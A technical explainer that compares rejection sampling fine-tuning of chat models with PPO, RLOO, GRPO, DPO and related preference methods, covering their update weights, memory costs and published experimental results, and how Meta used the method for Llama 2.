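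| Probability after one step | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the winner | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| RLOO | 0.475 | 0.148 | 0.266 | 0.111 |

SFT takes probability equally from all three losers. RLOO raises candidate 3, which scored above average, and takes the most from candidate 4.

RLOO and SFT also differ in how they affect answers that the developer didn't sample. RLOO's weights add up to zero, so its update leaves the probabilities of those answers almost unchanged. SFT's weights add up to 1, so any probability the winner gains has to come from the other answers the policy could give, including good ones that weren't sampled. The difference is less clear-cut in a real model, because answers share parameters and promoting one also promotes similar ones.

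At the start of a round, though, the missing negative weights matter less than the example suggests. The candidates come from the current policy, and ∇log π averages to zero over that policy's answers, so subtracting 1/K from every weight doesn't change the average update. Weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 therefore have the same average effect as 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. A candidate wins with probability F(r)^(K−1), so after the subtraction its weight averages F(r)^(K−1) − 1/K, which for K = 4 is negative for every answer below the 63rd percentile. SFT on winners thus makes poor answers less likely on average, but its updates are noisier than those of a method that uses negative weights explicitly.

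This equivalence weakens with every update in the round. The old candidates no longer represent the policy, so ∇log π no longer averages to zero over them, and training pulls the policy towards a fixed set of winning answers. Fresh answers and negative weights therefore partly substitute for each other, and a developer who discards the losing answers has more reason to keep rounds short.

Even with fresh answers, training only on the winning ones seems to make a policy less varied. Xiong and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems with GRPO and with their clipped version of rejection sampling fine-tuning, drawing new answers in every iteration. Entropy fell much faster with rejection sampling, which trained only on correct answers. The policy learned faster at first, but its progress slowed at around 100 iterations, once its entropy was low. Raising the upper clipping limit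 from 0.2 to 0.28 on one of the models kept its entropy steadier and improved the later results, which supports their explanation that the policy had stopped exploring.

Negative weights can also do harm. Xiong and colleagues tested REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and no baseline. If all the answers to a prompt are wrong, every weight is −1, and the update makes those answers less likely without indicating a better one. Removing these prompts improved training more than any other change they tried. GRPO in effect already removes them, since equal scores give zero advantages, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that this explains most of its advantage over plain REINFORCE.

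### DPO

DPO trains on preference pairs with a loss much like that of SFT, and needs neither a value model nor a score for each answer. Its derivation starts from the KL-regularised target π*, the policy that best trades off reward against divergence. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z

The second term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only differences between scores. DPO puts the policy being trained in the place of π* and fits it to the pairs in the way one would fit a reward model:

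loss = −log sigmoid(m), with m = β · log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β · log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

where y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. The gradient gives the better answer a weight of β · sigmoid(−m) and the worse one the same weight with a minus sign. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so m is 0 and, with β = 0.1, the weights are 0.05 and −0.05. Suppose training makes the better answer e² times as likely as before and the worse one e³ times less likely. Then m is 0.5, and the weights have shrunk to 0.038 and −0.038. A pair has less influence the better the policy already separates it.

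The DPO loss includes the KL penalty through β. A larger β makes the margin m grow faster, so a preference pair loses its influence after a smaller change in the policy. But the loss measures change only on the answers in the dataset. PPO, RLOO and GRPO measure it on answers sampled from the current policy, so they can detect drift that offline DPO would miss.

The loss also depends only on how the better answer's likelihood changes relative to the worse one's, so it can fall even when the policy gives the better answer less often. For example, if the better answer becomes e times less likely and the worse one e⁶ times less likely, m is again 0.5 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47. This can't happen with SFT on winners, because its loss falls only when the winners become more likely.

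The offline, iterative and online versions of DPO share this loss and differ in where the pairs come from. In the original, offline version, the developer collects all the pairs before training, and they may come from other models. In iterative DPO, an intermediate version of the policy generates new answers each round, and a reward model or other judge labels them. Xiong and colleagues cite several studies in which this greatly improved results. In online DPO, the developer draws two or more answers from the current policy for each update, has a reward model or other judge choose the better and the worse, and updates the policy once on that pair.

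### Offline methods that use the losers

Three methods let a developer who already has K scored candidates per prompt use the rejected ones as a training signal without moving to online training.

Liu and colleagues proposed RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimisation) in 2023 as a way to choose which answers go into the pairs. They argue that the DPO loss estimates the KL-regularised target best when the pairs come from that target, but a developer usually has only answers from the SFT model. RSO therefore applies the exact rejection sampling rule to the candidates, replacing r_max with the highest score among them. With β = 0.5, it would accept the four candidates above with probabilities of 1, 0.45, 0.67 and 0.37. With β = 0.1, the probabilities are 1, 0.02, 0.14 and 0.01, which is close to keeping only the highest-scoring candidate. RSO forms its pairs from the accepted answers,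 which approximately follow the target to the extent that the reward model is reliable. Liu and colleagues report that RSO consistently beat DPO and SLiC, another offline method that trains on pairs, on three tasks, as judged by both human raters and language models.

RS-DPO, which Khaki and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead selects pairs by the gap in reward. It draws K answers to each prompt from the SFT model, scores them, and keeps every pair whose gap exceeds a threshold. The four candidates form six pairs, and a threshold of 0.25 keeps three of them: 0.7 with 0.2, 0.7 with 0.3, and 0.5 with 0.2. DPO then trains on these pairs. The threshold removes close pairs, which the reward model is most likely to misorder. A prompt whose answers differ clearly in reward contributes several pairs. Khaki and colleagues report that RS-DPO outperforms rejection sampling, PPO and ordinary DPO.

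RRHF (rank responses to align with human feedback), which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the whole ranking. For each candidate it calculates pᵢ, the average log-probability per token, and minimises

loss = Σ max(0, pᵢ − pⱼ) − log π(y_best | x), summed over all pairs in which i scores lower than j

The first part is positive only when the policy gives the worse answer of a pair a higher average log-probability. Suppose the four candidates have average log-probabilities of −1.2, −1.0, −1.1 and −1.5. Candidate 2 is too likely by 0.2 compared with candidate 1 and by 0.1 compared with candidate 3, and candidate 3 is too likely by 0.1 compared with candidate 1, so the sum is 0.4. Candidate 4 is the least likely, as it should be, and adds nothing. Once the order is right, the worse answers no longer affect training, and only the second part, SFT on the best answer, remains. On a public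 set of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, Yuan and colleagues found RRHF comparable to PPO in both reward and human judgements. RRHF has no reference model and therefore no KL penalty.

All three results come from the methods' own developers, who had more reason to tune their method than the alternatives. PPO in particular is a weak benchmark when run by people with little experience of it, because its results depend heavily on its settings.

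*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) groups RSO with rejection sampling fine-tuning because both accept or reject answers before optimisation starts. It proposes an intermediate method that makes acceptance a smooth function inside the update, so training can adjust how much each answer counts.

### Memory and computation

Ahmadian and colleagues point out that PPO needs up to four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the value model and the reward model. The value model is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, and must also be trained. RLOO and GRPO don't use one. Rejection sampling fine-tuning needs only one model at a time, because the policy generates all the answers before the reward model scores them, and scoring ends before training begins.

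The table shows the estimated memory for models with 8 billion parameters each, assuming 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training, including gradients and optimiser state, and 2 bytes per parameter for a model used only for inference.

| Method | Models in memory together | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | The policy or the reward model | 128 in training, 16 otherwise |
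| Offline DPO | Policy and reference model | 144 |
| RLOO or GRPO | Policy, reference model and reward model | 160 |
| PPO | All four | 288 |

These figures leave out the memory for the text, which can be large when answers are long. A developer can lower the figures by running the reward model on separate machines or, for offline DPO, by calculating the reference model's probabilities in advance. Dropping the KL term from GRPO saves another 16 GB.

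Rejection sampling also trains on fewer tokens. In the earlier estimate with 10,000 prompts and K = 16, generation, scoring and training together took 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. RLOO would train on all 80 million generated tokens instead of 5 million and run the reference model on them too, which raises the total to 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 2.7 times as much, but the model would learn from every answer. Only experiments can show which method reaches a given quality with less compute, because that depends on how many answers each needs.

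### Running and tuning the system

An online algorithm switches between generating and training throughout the run. The two place different demands on hardware, and the developer must copy the new parameters into the generation software after each cycle. When Llama 2-Chat's developers spread the model across many machines to train it with PPO, generation became about 20 times slower. They solved this by gathering the parameters on each machine before generating and freeing the memory afterwards. With rejection sampling, a developer switches once per round and can generate the candidates on different hardware or at a different time. If training fails, the developer can reuse the scored candidates.

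PPO also has the most settings. Besides the learning rate, β and the batch size, the developer chooses the clipping range, the number of updates per batch, the value model's learning rate and how the value model feeds into the advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues consider PPO hard to get working without specialist experience. RLOO removes the clipping and the value model, along with their settings, but adds the number of answers per prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than other algorithms, since the comparison within the group is its only source of information. Rejection sampling has only K, the temperature and the ordinary SFT settings, and a developer can compare several learning rates on the same set of winners without generating new answers.

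Offline DPO and the three offline methods above let people inspect the training data before the policy changes, as rejection sampling does. In an online run, each batch affects the policy within minutes of being generated. The developer can filter answers with a program inside the loop, but if only a human reader would notice a fault, the policy has usually learned it before anyone finds it. The remedy is to restore an earlier checkpoint and correct the reward.

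## Experiments comparing rejection sampling with online methods

Experiments that compare rejection sampling fine-tuning with an online method usually change several things at once. The online method trains on answers from a more recent version of the model, but it may also learn from answers that rejection sampling would discard, sample a different number of answers, or update fewer weights to save memory. So the final scores are hard to interpret without the details of each training run.

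### An early comparison with PPO

In 2023, Dong and colleagues compared PPO with RAFT, their version of rejection sampling fine-tuning, on LLaMA-7B. Both methods started from the same SFT model and used prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Both also used the same 3-billion-parameter reward model, which picked the preferred answer in about 75% of held-out pairs. That reward model also scored the trained models' answers to 4,608 test prompts. In the table, β is the starting weight of PPO's KL penalty, and RAFT ran at a temperature of 1.0.

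| Model | Average test score | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145.4 |
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | 127.8 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 | 125.0 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 146.1 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156.2 |

In the paper's main comparison, RAFT scored 2.294 and PPO scored 2.077. With the weaker KL penalty, however, PPO scored about the same as RAFT with K = 8, which reached 2.143 at a temperature of 1.0 and 2.180 at 0.85. RAFT had a clearer lead with K = 16 (2.251 at a temperature of 0.85) and K = 32. PPO's higher score under the weaker penalty came with worse perplexity. RAFT balanced score and perplexity better at scores above about 1.85. Below that, the researchers say, PPO may be the better choice for a developer who wants to change the model only slightly.

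GPT-4 and seven human experts also compared answers to 100 test prompts. RAFT used K = 32 in every row.

| Opponent | Judge | RAFT wins | PPO wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, β = 0.1 | GPT-4 | 65 | 32 | 3 |
| PPO, β = 0.1 | People | 66 | 14 | 20 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | GPT-4 | 69 | 28 | 3 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | People | 44 | 32 | 24 |

Three of the four results clearly favour RAFT. The fourth, in which people compared RAFT with the higher-scoring PPO model, is inconclusive, because a split at least as uneven as 44 to 32 would occur about one time in five if the two models were equally good. RAFT's answers were also 22% to 25% longer than PPO's, and the extra detail may explain some of the judges' preference for them.

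The fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours, compared with 5 to 7 hours for RAFT. The researchers trained all the model's weights with RAFT, but PPO ran out of memory when they tried this, so they used it to train only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen model. Adapters reduce the computation in each PPO update, so the time comparison, if anything, favors PPO, but they may have limited how much PPO could learn. The researchers tried three KL weights and two learning rates for PPO but left its sampling settings at the software's defaults, whereas they experimented with RAFT's temperature.

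This experiment compares RAFT and PPO as complete training setups on the same hardware, which is useful to a developer choosing between them. It doesn't isolate the effect of sampling new answers more often or of learning from poor answers, because PPO did both and also trained fewer weights. RAFT drew new candidates once per round, much less often than PPO, and discarded the lower-scoring ones.

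### Fresh answers with and without the losers

Ahmadian and colleagues drew RAFT's candidates from the current policy throughout training and made two updates on each batch, as they did for RLOO and PPO. RAFT was therefore an online method in their experiments, and its gap to RLOO comes mainly from discarding lower-scoring candidates, not from stale data.

The experiments covered three settings: Pythia-6.9B trained on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries; Pythia-6.9B trained on HH-RLHF; and LLaMA-7B trained on HH-RLHF. Within each setting, every method that needed a reward model used the same one. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the original answers in each dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won, at the checkpoint with the highest test reward.

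| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Pythia | HH-RLHF, LLaMA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, K = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 61.9 |
| RAFT, K = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 59.5 |
| RLOO, K = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 61.3 |
| RAFT, K = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 56.1 |
| REINFORCE, one answer per prompt | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 54.6 |
| Offline DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 55.8 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 42.9 |

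RLOO had a higher win rate than RAFT in all six matched comparisons. Its lead averaged 5.3 percentage points with K = 2 and 2.4 with K = 4. With K = 4, the lead shrank to 1.6 and 0.8 points in the two HH-RLHF settings, but on TL;DR it grew from 2.1 to 4.7 points. If the win rates come from about 1,000 prompts, as the test rewards do, a difference of less than about four points could be due to chance. In one setting, RLOO did 3.9 points worse with K = 4 than with K = 2, probably by chance.

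RLOO's advantage is clearer in the reward curves, where RLOO with K = 2 matched or beat RAFT with K = 4 in every setting, using half as many answers per step. But both values are far below the 10 to 30 candidates that Meta drew for Llama 3, so it is unclear how large RLOO's lead is at the values developers use.

Negative weights alone don't guarantee better results than RAFT. The REINFORCE run in the table also made low-scoring answers less likely, but it did slightly worse on average than RAFT with K = 2. However, it drew only one answer per prompt, half as many as RAFT. It compared that answer's reward with the average over all of training so far, so on a difficult prompt, even a relatively good answer can fall below the average and become less likely.

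#### Penalties and noise

The researchers trained Pythia on HH-RLHF with K = 2 and varied the KL penalty. With the weakest penalty, RLOO and RAFT ended at the same KL divergence from the reference model, but RLOO had the higher reward. RLOO's lead in that run therefore can't be explained by its having moved further from the reference model. With stronger penalties, RAFT did worse than RLOO on both reward and KL divergence.

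In another test, they added random noise to the reward model's scores, with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5. At the two higher levels, training reward fell much more for RAFT than for RLOO.

An invented example with K = 2 suggests why. Suppose one answer truly scores 1.5 points higher than the other, and each score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. The better answer gets the higher noisy score only 64% of the time. RAFT trains on the worse answer at full weight in the other 36% of cases, so its net push towards the better answer falls to 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 of what it would be without noise. RLOO weights the two answers by the difference in their noisy scores. This difference varies widely but still averages 1.5, so over many prompts RLOO pushes towards better answers as strongly as it would without noise.

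Dong and colleagues had expected ranking to make RAFT more robust to noise than PPO. But ranking doesn't protect against noise large enough to change the order of the candidates. RLOO's robustness doesn't extend to systematic errors such as a bias towards length. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study reward over-optimisation.

#### A weak PPO baseline

PPO's results in this experiment are poor enough to suggest a problem with the runs. On HH-RLHF, the PPO-trained LLaMA model's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 62.4 for RAFT, both with K = 4. When asked why stretching too hard hurts, the PPO model replied in one short sentence, while the RLOO model explained the cause and advised stretching gradually. In the earlier comparison, which used the same base model and dataset, PPO shortened answers by only 12%.

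The researchers tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RAFT and RLOO. They attribute PPO's low scores to its design, in particular to treating every token as a separate decision. The token-level design may contribute, but it can't explain the whole failure, because with LLaMA a simpler policy-gradient method that also works token by token won 52.3% of comparisons, while PPO won 32.0%. RAFT's 31-point lead over PPO in that setting is therefore weak evidence for rejection sampling. The comparison between RAFT and RLOO is much more reliable.

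### Offline answers with and without the losers

The effect of training on losing answers can also be tested without fresh sampling, by generating all the answers in advance and changing only the training loss. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for comparing methods of learning from preferences, includes such a test. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 10,000 instructions and had it write two answers to each of another 10,000. Simulated annotators, made from 13 combinations of language models and prompts, chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers then flipped a quarter of the choices at random to imitate the inconsistency of human judgements.

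One method continued SFT on the preferred answer in each pair, which amounts to keeping the best of two with the annotator in place of a reward model. DPO trained on the same kind of pairs but also used the rejected answers. Simulated annotators compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 test instructions. The starting model won 36.7% of the time, SFT on preferred answers left it at 36.6%, and DPO raised it to 46.8%. The standard error of each figure is about 1.7 points, so chance can't explain DPO's gain.

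The rejected answers may explain less of DPO's advantage than this comparison suggests. Keeping the better of two answers can at most double an answer's probability, and the limit is lower when a quarter of the labels are flipped. DPO has no such limit. Its loss keeps widening the margin between the two answers until it is large, so DPO can move the policy much further on the same pairs. Rejection sampling could also make a larger change with a higher K or more rounds, but this comparison didn't test either.

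How a method uses rejected answers also matters. Another method in *AlpacaFarm* labeled each answer as preferred or rejected, trained the model on both kinds, and then prompted it for a preferred one. The resulting model won only 32.4% of the time, less often than the starting model.

In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with stronger selection. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 9,000 conversations, then sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1. They trained one model by SFT on the highest-scoring answer and others by DPO on that answer paired with a lower-scoring one. One set of runs used 10,300 HH-RLHF prompts, and the other used 12,193 prompts from the WebGPT comparisons. They evaluated the models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, and on 300 AlpacaEval questions, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of text-davinci-003.

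| Training | HH-RLHF: MT-Bench | HH-RLHF: AlpacaEval (%) | WebGPT: MT-Bench | WebGPT: AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.12 | 60.2 | 5.12 | 60.2 |
| SFT on the best of 16 | 4.84 | 60.2 | 5.15 | 68.2 |
| DPO, best and a random loser | 5.07 | 70.0 | 5.04 | 69.9 |
| DPO, best and worst | 5.34 | 72.5 | 5.24 | 69.2 |
| PPO | 5.22 | 69.2 | 4.95 | 65.2 |

Adding the worst answer raised the AlpacaEval result by 12.3 points on HH-RLHF prompts but by only 1.0 on WebGPT prompts, where the gain was well within the difference's standard error of nearly 4 points. Rejection sampling with the HH-RLHF prompts had no effect on AlpacaEval and lowered the MT-Bench rating. With the WebGPT prompts, the same reward model and the same K, it reached 71.0% on AlpacaEval. (The table's WebGPT columns use a reward model trained on less data.) Rejection sampling can therefore work in this setup,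 and the HH-RLHF run probably had a problem specific to that run. Khaki and colleagues suggest that a single round of SFT may overfit.

The choice of loser also affected MT-Bench scores. Pairing the best answer with a random loser left both models below their starting scores. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 answers is on average 3.5 standard deviations above the worst but only 1.9 above a random loser. A random loser is therefore more likely than the worst answer to be a good answer, which DPO then makes less probable.

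### One offline round against PPO

*AlpacaFarm* also compares PPO with expert iteration, its name for rejection sampling fine-tuning. The paper describes only one round of expert iteration, which uses new instructions. The researchers trained and evaluated these methods once with simulated annotators and once with people. The results are win rates against text-davinci-003, with standard errors of about 1.7 or 1.8 points.

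| Method | Simulated annotators (%) | Human annotators (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Best-of-1,024 sampling, no further training | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |

In the human evaluation, expert iteration gained only 1.4 points over the starting model, which could be chance, while PPO gained 10.8. PPO also scored slightly higher than best-of-1,024 sampling. That difference is only 1.8 standard errors, but it suggests that even a model that perfectly imitated best-of-1,024 sampling would not have caught up with PPO.

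One reason is over-optimisation. With both human and simulated annotators, win rates first rose and then fell as training or selection pushed the reward model's score higher. The researchers also tried a single GPT-4 prompt as the annotator. It agreed with people slightly more often than the simulated pool did, but its labels were much more consistent. With these labels, win rates kept rising and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contradicting the human results. Which method wins can therefore depend on how noisy the preference labels are, and comparisons that use very consistent AI labels may overstate the benefit of strong selection.

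Answer length may also explain some of PPO's lead over expert iteration. PPO's answers were often longer than the starting model's, and both human and simulated annotators preferred longer answers. Human annotators even preferred the 7-billion-parameter PPO model to ChatGPT, probably because the researchers had limited ChatGPT's answers to fewer than 1,000 characters.

PPO's advantage was less consistent in the experiments of Khaki and colleagues. On AlpacaEval, it beat SFT on the best of 16 answers by 9.0 points with HH-RLHF prompts, but trailed by 3.0 points with WebGPT prompts, and by 1.2 points when both methods used the better reward model. PPO worked under tighter limits. To fit it into memory, the researchers trained only adapters and stored the policy and reward model at 8-bit precision. PPO also generated at most 12,800 answers (64 in each of 150 to 200 steps), while rejection sampling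 generated 164,800 for the HH-RLHF prompts alone. With as many answers, PPO might have done better or might have over-optimised the reward model.

These rejection sampling runs each used a single round, whereas Meta and Dong and colleagues repeated the cycle of sampling and fine-tuning. RAFT did best against PPO in the experiment that ran 10 or more rounds. This is consistent with the idea that repeated rounds make up for much of what a single round lacks, but the PPO runs differ too much in quality to prove it.

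### How far results on mathematics carry over

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, by Xiong and colleagues, compared RAFT with GRPO, also using freshly sampled answers for both methods but on mathematics problems. GRPO overtook the clipped version of RAFT once RAFT's answers had become less varied, so training on wrong answers, which RAFT discards, seems to help partly by keeping the policy exploring.

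The loss of variety probably also occurs in chat models, because it comes from repeatedly training on the selected responses rather than from the type of reward. The final gap is less likely to be the same size.

Unlike a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, a chat answer that loses a comparison may be nearly as good as the winner. Meta's reward model barely beat chance at picking the better answer in such pairs, so lowering the probability of the losing answer is almost as likely to harm the policy as to help it. RLOO gives these pairs little weight, but GRPO may not.

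A correctness check is also harder to exploit than a reward model. In mathematics, the method that raises the reward faster is usually better, at least until it stops improving, but in chat it may just over-optimise sooner. Comparing two chat methods after the same number of steps therefore favours whichever is nearer its peak quality, so a fair test has to evaluate several checkpoints with an independent judge.

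Finally, Xiong and colleagues found it very useful to remove prompts on which every answer is wrong, but a reward model can't identify those prompts. In chat, four poor answers might score −3.0, −3.1, −3.2 and −3.3. GRPO would give the first a weight of 1.34, the same as if the scores were 3.3, 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0, and rejection sampling would also train on it as the best answer. To filter out these prompts, a developer would need a scorer whose values are comparable between prompts.

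### Differences among online methods

The results also depend on which online method is compared with rejection sampling. *Beyond Importance Sampling*, from April 2026, compares several online methods on a newer chat model but has no rejection sampling baseline. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on HH-RLHF's helpfulness prompts for 400 iterations, with four answers per prompt and three random seeds per method.

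| Method | Reward | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.211 ± 0.046 | 0.434 ± 0.054 |
| GRPO | 0.236 ± 0.023 | 0.778 ± 0.153 |
| The paper's own method, RGPO | 0.243 ± 0.056 | 0.364 ± 0.019 |

The paper presents RGPO's reward as 14.8% higher than PPO's, but the difference of 0.032 is smaller than the variation between seeds. The differences in KL are larger, and comparing rewards alone would not have shown them. GRPO moved about twice as far from the reference model as the other two, mainly because the researchers ran it without a KL penalty.

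The variation between seeds is also a reason for caution about the older experiments, since most of them report only one result for each method. The rewards in this experiment also come from the reward model used in training, and no human or independent judge evaluated the outputs.

### Explanations of the online advantage

Online methods could do better because their data cover more useful answers, because they learn from negative examples, or because learning to compare answers does not teach a model everything it needs to generate good ones. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the experiments support some more strongly than others.

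#### Coverage

A fixed dataset may lack the answers that a better policy would give. Dong and colleagues cite theoretical work on offline reinforcement learning, according to which training can match the best policy only if the data cover every answer that policy might give. This is impossible for a language model because there are too many possible answers. Drawing new answers from the policy as it improves avoids the problem, because the new data cover answers close to those it currently gives.

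Khaki and colleagues found some support for using the model's own answers. With HH-RLHF prompts, DPO on the best and worst of 16 answers from the model reached 72.5% on AlpacaEval, while DPO on the same number of the dataset's original pairs reached 65.3%. With WebGPT prompts, the figures were 69.2% and 65.6%. But the best and worst of 16 answers also differ more in quality than an ordinary pair, so coverage isn't the only possible cause, and neither difference is much larger than chance could produce.

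Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the explanation more directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They found a clear advantage for online methods in experiments on reward over-optimisation, then ran controlled tests of possible causes. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap by itself. If that holds for chat models generally, offline methods will need more than a larger or better dataset to match online training.

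The simulated results in *AlpacaFarm* are an exception, because sampling fresh answers during training brought no measurable benefit. DPO trained on answers sampled once from the starting model and reached 46.8%, the same as PPO, which samples fresh ones. This may be because DPO's answers came from the model itself and training was short enough for them to remain relevant.

#### Negative examples

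The evidence for learning from worse answers is more direct. RLOO did better than RAFT when both used equally fresh answers, including in a run where both had moved equally far from the reference model. In *AlpacaFarm*, DPO also beat SFT trained on preferred answers. Gui and colleagues brought their model much closer to the best-of-K distribution by contrasting the best candidate with the worst.

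The benefit ranges from about 1 point to more than 12. It was smallest in the comparisons where rejection sampling worked well, such as RAFT with K = 4 on HH-RLHF and the best of 16 on WebGPT prompts. This would make sense if losing responses mainly make training more efficient, since a developer can compensate for some inefficiency by drawing more candidates. The single-round comparisons mix the effect of negative examples with that of the larger changes DPO makes to the policy.

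#### Judging and generating

The Google DeepMind researchers found that offline training made policies better at identifying which of two answers was preferred, but worse at generating answers. Online training had the opposite effect. How the answers are sampled seems to affect which skill a policy acquires.

DPO can make a policy better at ranking a good answer above a bad one while making it less likely to generate the good one. Suppose a policy gives a good answer with probability 0.4, a bad one with probability 0.4 and a third, which isn't in the training data, with probability 0.2. After training, these probabilities are 0.2, 0.02 and 0.78. The policy is now ten times as likely to give the good answer as the bad one, so it ranks the pair correctly and its DPO loss has fallen. But it usually gives the third answer, which has not been scored. An online method would soon sample that answer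 and score it.

This problem is less serious for rejection sampling fine-tuning, because SFT directly raises the probability of the selected answers. Results showing that offline DPO performs worse than online training therefore don't directly apply to rejection sampling, even though both methods can train on answers drawn in advance.

Judging answers may also be easier to learn than writing them. A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons could recognise good answers that a policy trained on the same comparisons wouldn't produce. Rejection sampling would share this advantage with PPO and RLOO, since all three use a reward model to score new answers. In the simulated runs of *AlpacaFarm*, SFT directly on the preferred answers gained nothing. Expert iteration, which trained a reward model on the same preferences and used it to select new answers, gained 5.2 points. It also had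 more instructions and could choose from more candidates, so not all of this gain comes from the reward model. DPO also matched PPO without a separate reward model, which this explanation alone wouldn't predict.

A more decisive experiment would train copies of one model in four ways, using either answers sampled during training or a fixed set, and either including or leaving out the rejected answers. Each run would get the same number of answers and be repeated with several seeds. Human judges would then compare the models both at equal KL divergence from the starting model and at their best checkpoints.

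### The results in one table

The "winners only" column gives the result for rejection sampling fine-tuning or a close equivalent. The rows use different scales and judges, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Alternative | Measure | Winners only | Alternative's result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, LLaMA-7B, HH-RLHF, K = 32 | PPO, β = 0.1 | Reward model score | 2.294 | 2.077 | PPO trained only adapters |
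| Same models and data | PPO, β = 0.05 | Human wins in 100 comparisons | 44 | 32 | Could be chance |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B, TL;DR, K = 4 | RLOO | GPT-4 win rate (%) | 73.2 | 77.9 | Small K |
| Same, HH-RLHF | RLOO | GPT-4 win rate (%) | 42.1 | 43.7 | Could be chance |
| Same, LLaMA-7B, HH-RLHF | RLOO | GPT-4 win rate (%) | 63.3 | 64.1 | Could be chance |
| Same, Pythia-6.9B, TL;DR | PPO | GPT-4 win rate (%) | 73.2 | 67.6 | Weak PPO baseline |
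| *AlpacaFarm*, LLaMA-7B, best of two | Offline DPO | Simulated win rate (%) | 36.6 | 46.8 | DPO can move the policy further |
| Same, expert iteration | PPO | Human win rate (%) | 45.7 | 55.1 | One round, and judges favoured length |
| Khaki and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, HH-RLHF, K = 16 | PPO | AlpacaEval (%) | 60.2 | 69.2 | One round, with no gain over the starting model |
| Same, WebGPT prompts | PPO | AlpacaEval (%) | 68.2 | 65.2 | PPO drew far fewer answers |
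| Same, WebGPT prompts | DPO, best and worst | AlpacaEval (%) | 68.2 | 69.2 | Could be chance |

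## Where chat-model developers use it in training

Rejection sampling fine-tuning needs only a model that can already answer, a scorer and software for SFT, so a developer can use it at almost any point after pretraining. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists three such points: after instruction tuning, after reinforcement learning, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta at first used it as the main way to train the model on human preferences, and later as a stage before PPO. For Llama 3, Meta used it to produce SFT data before training the model with DPO. DeepSeek used it between two stages of reinforcement learning.

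### Llama 2: alone at first, then before PPO

Meta's developers first trained Llama 2-Chat with supervised fine-tuning on 27,540 annotated examples they had collected. They then trained five successive versions on human preferences. Annotators compared answers in weekly batches, producing over a million comparisons in total. For each new version, the developers updated the reward models, sampled candidate answers from the latest model and trained on the ones the reward models scored highest.

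Until the fourth version of Llama 2-Chat, Meta used only rejection sampling fine-tuning to train the policy on preferences. After that, Meta ran PPO on the model produced by rejection sampling before drawing new candidate responses.

The 70-billion-parameter model generated all the candidates, but the developers ran PPO on each model size. A PPO run took 200 to 400 iterations of 512 answers, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 answers. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so its full run lasted between 18 and 37 hours. During PPO, the developers used the safety reward model's score for prompts tagged as risky and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness reward model's score for everything else.

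#### What the evaluations measured

To save money, the developers first compared versions of Llama 2-Chat using their own reward models. By that measure, it beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version, when rejection sampling was still the only method used. Because those reward models may favour the model trained on them, the developers also had GPT-4 compare the answers, presented in random order. The lead was smaller, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. The test set had 584 prompts for helpfulness and 1,586 for safety.

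The developers also checked for over-optimisation by scoring each version with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. Its scores did not diverge from those of their own reward models. The developers suggest that updating the models in repeated rounds may have helped prevent divergence.

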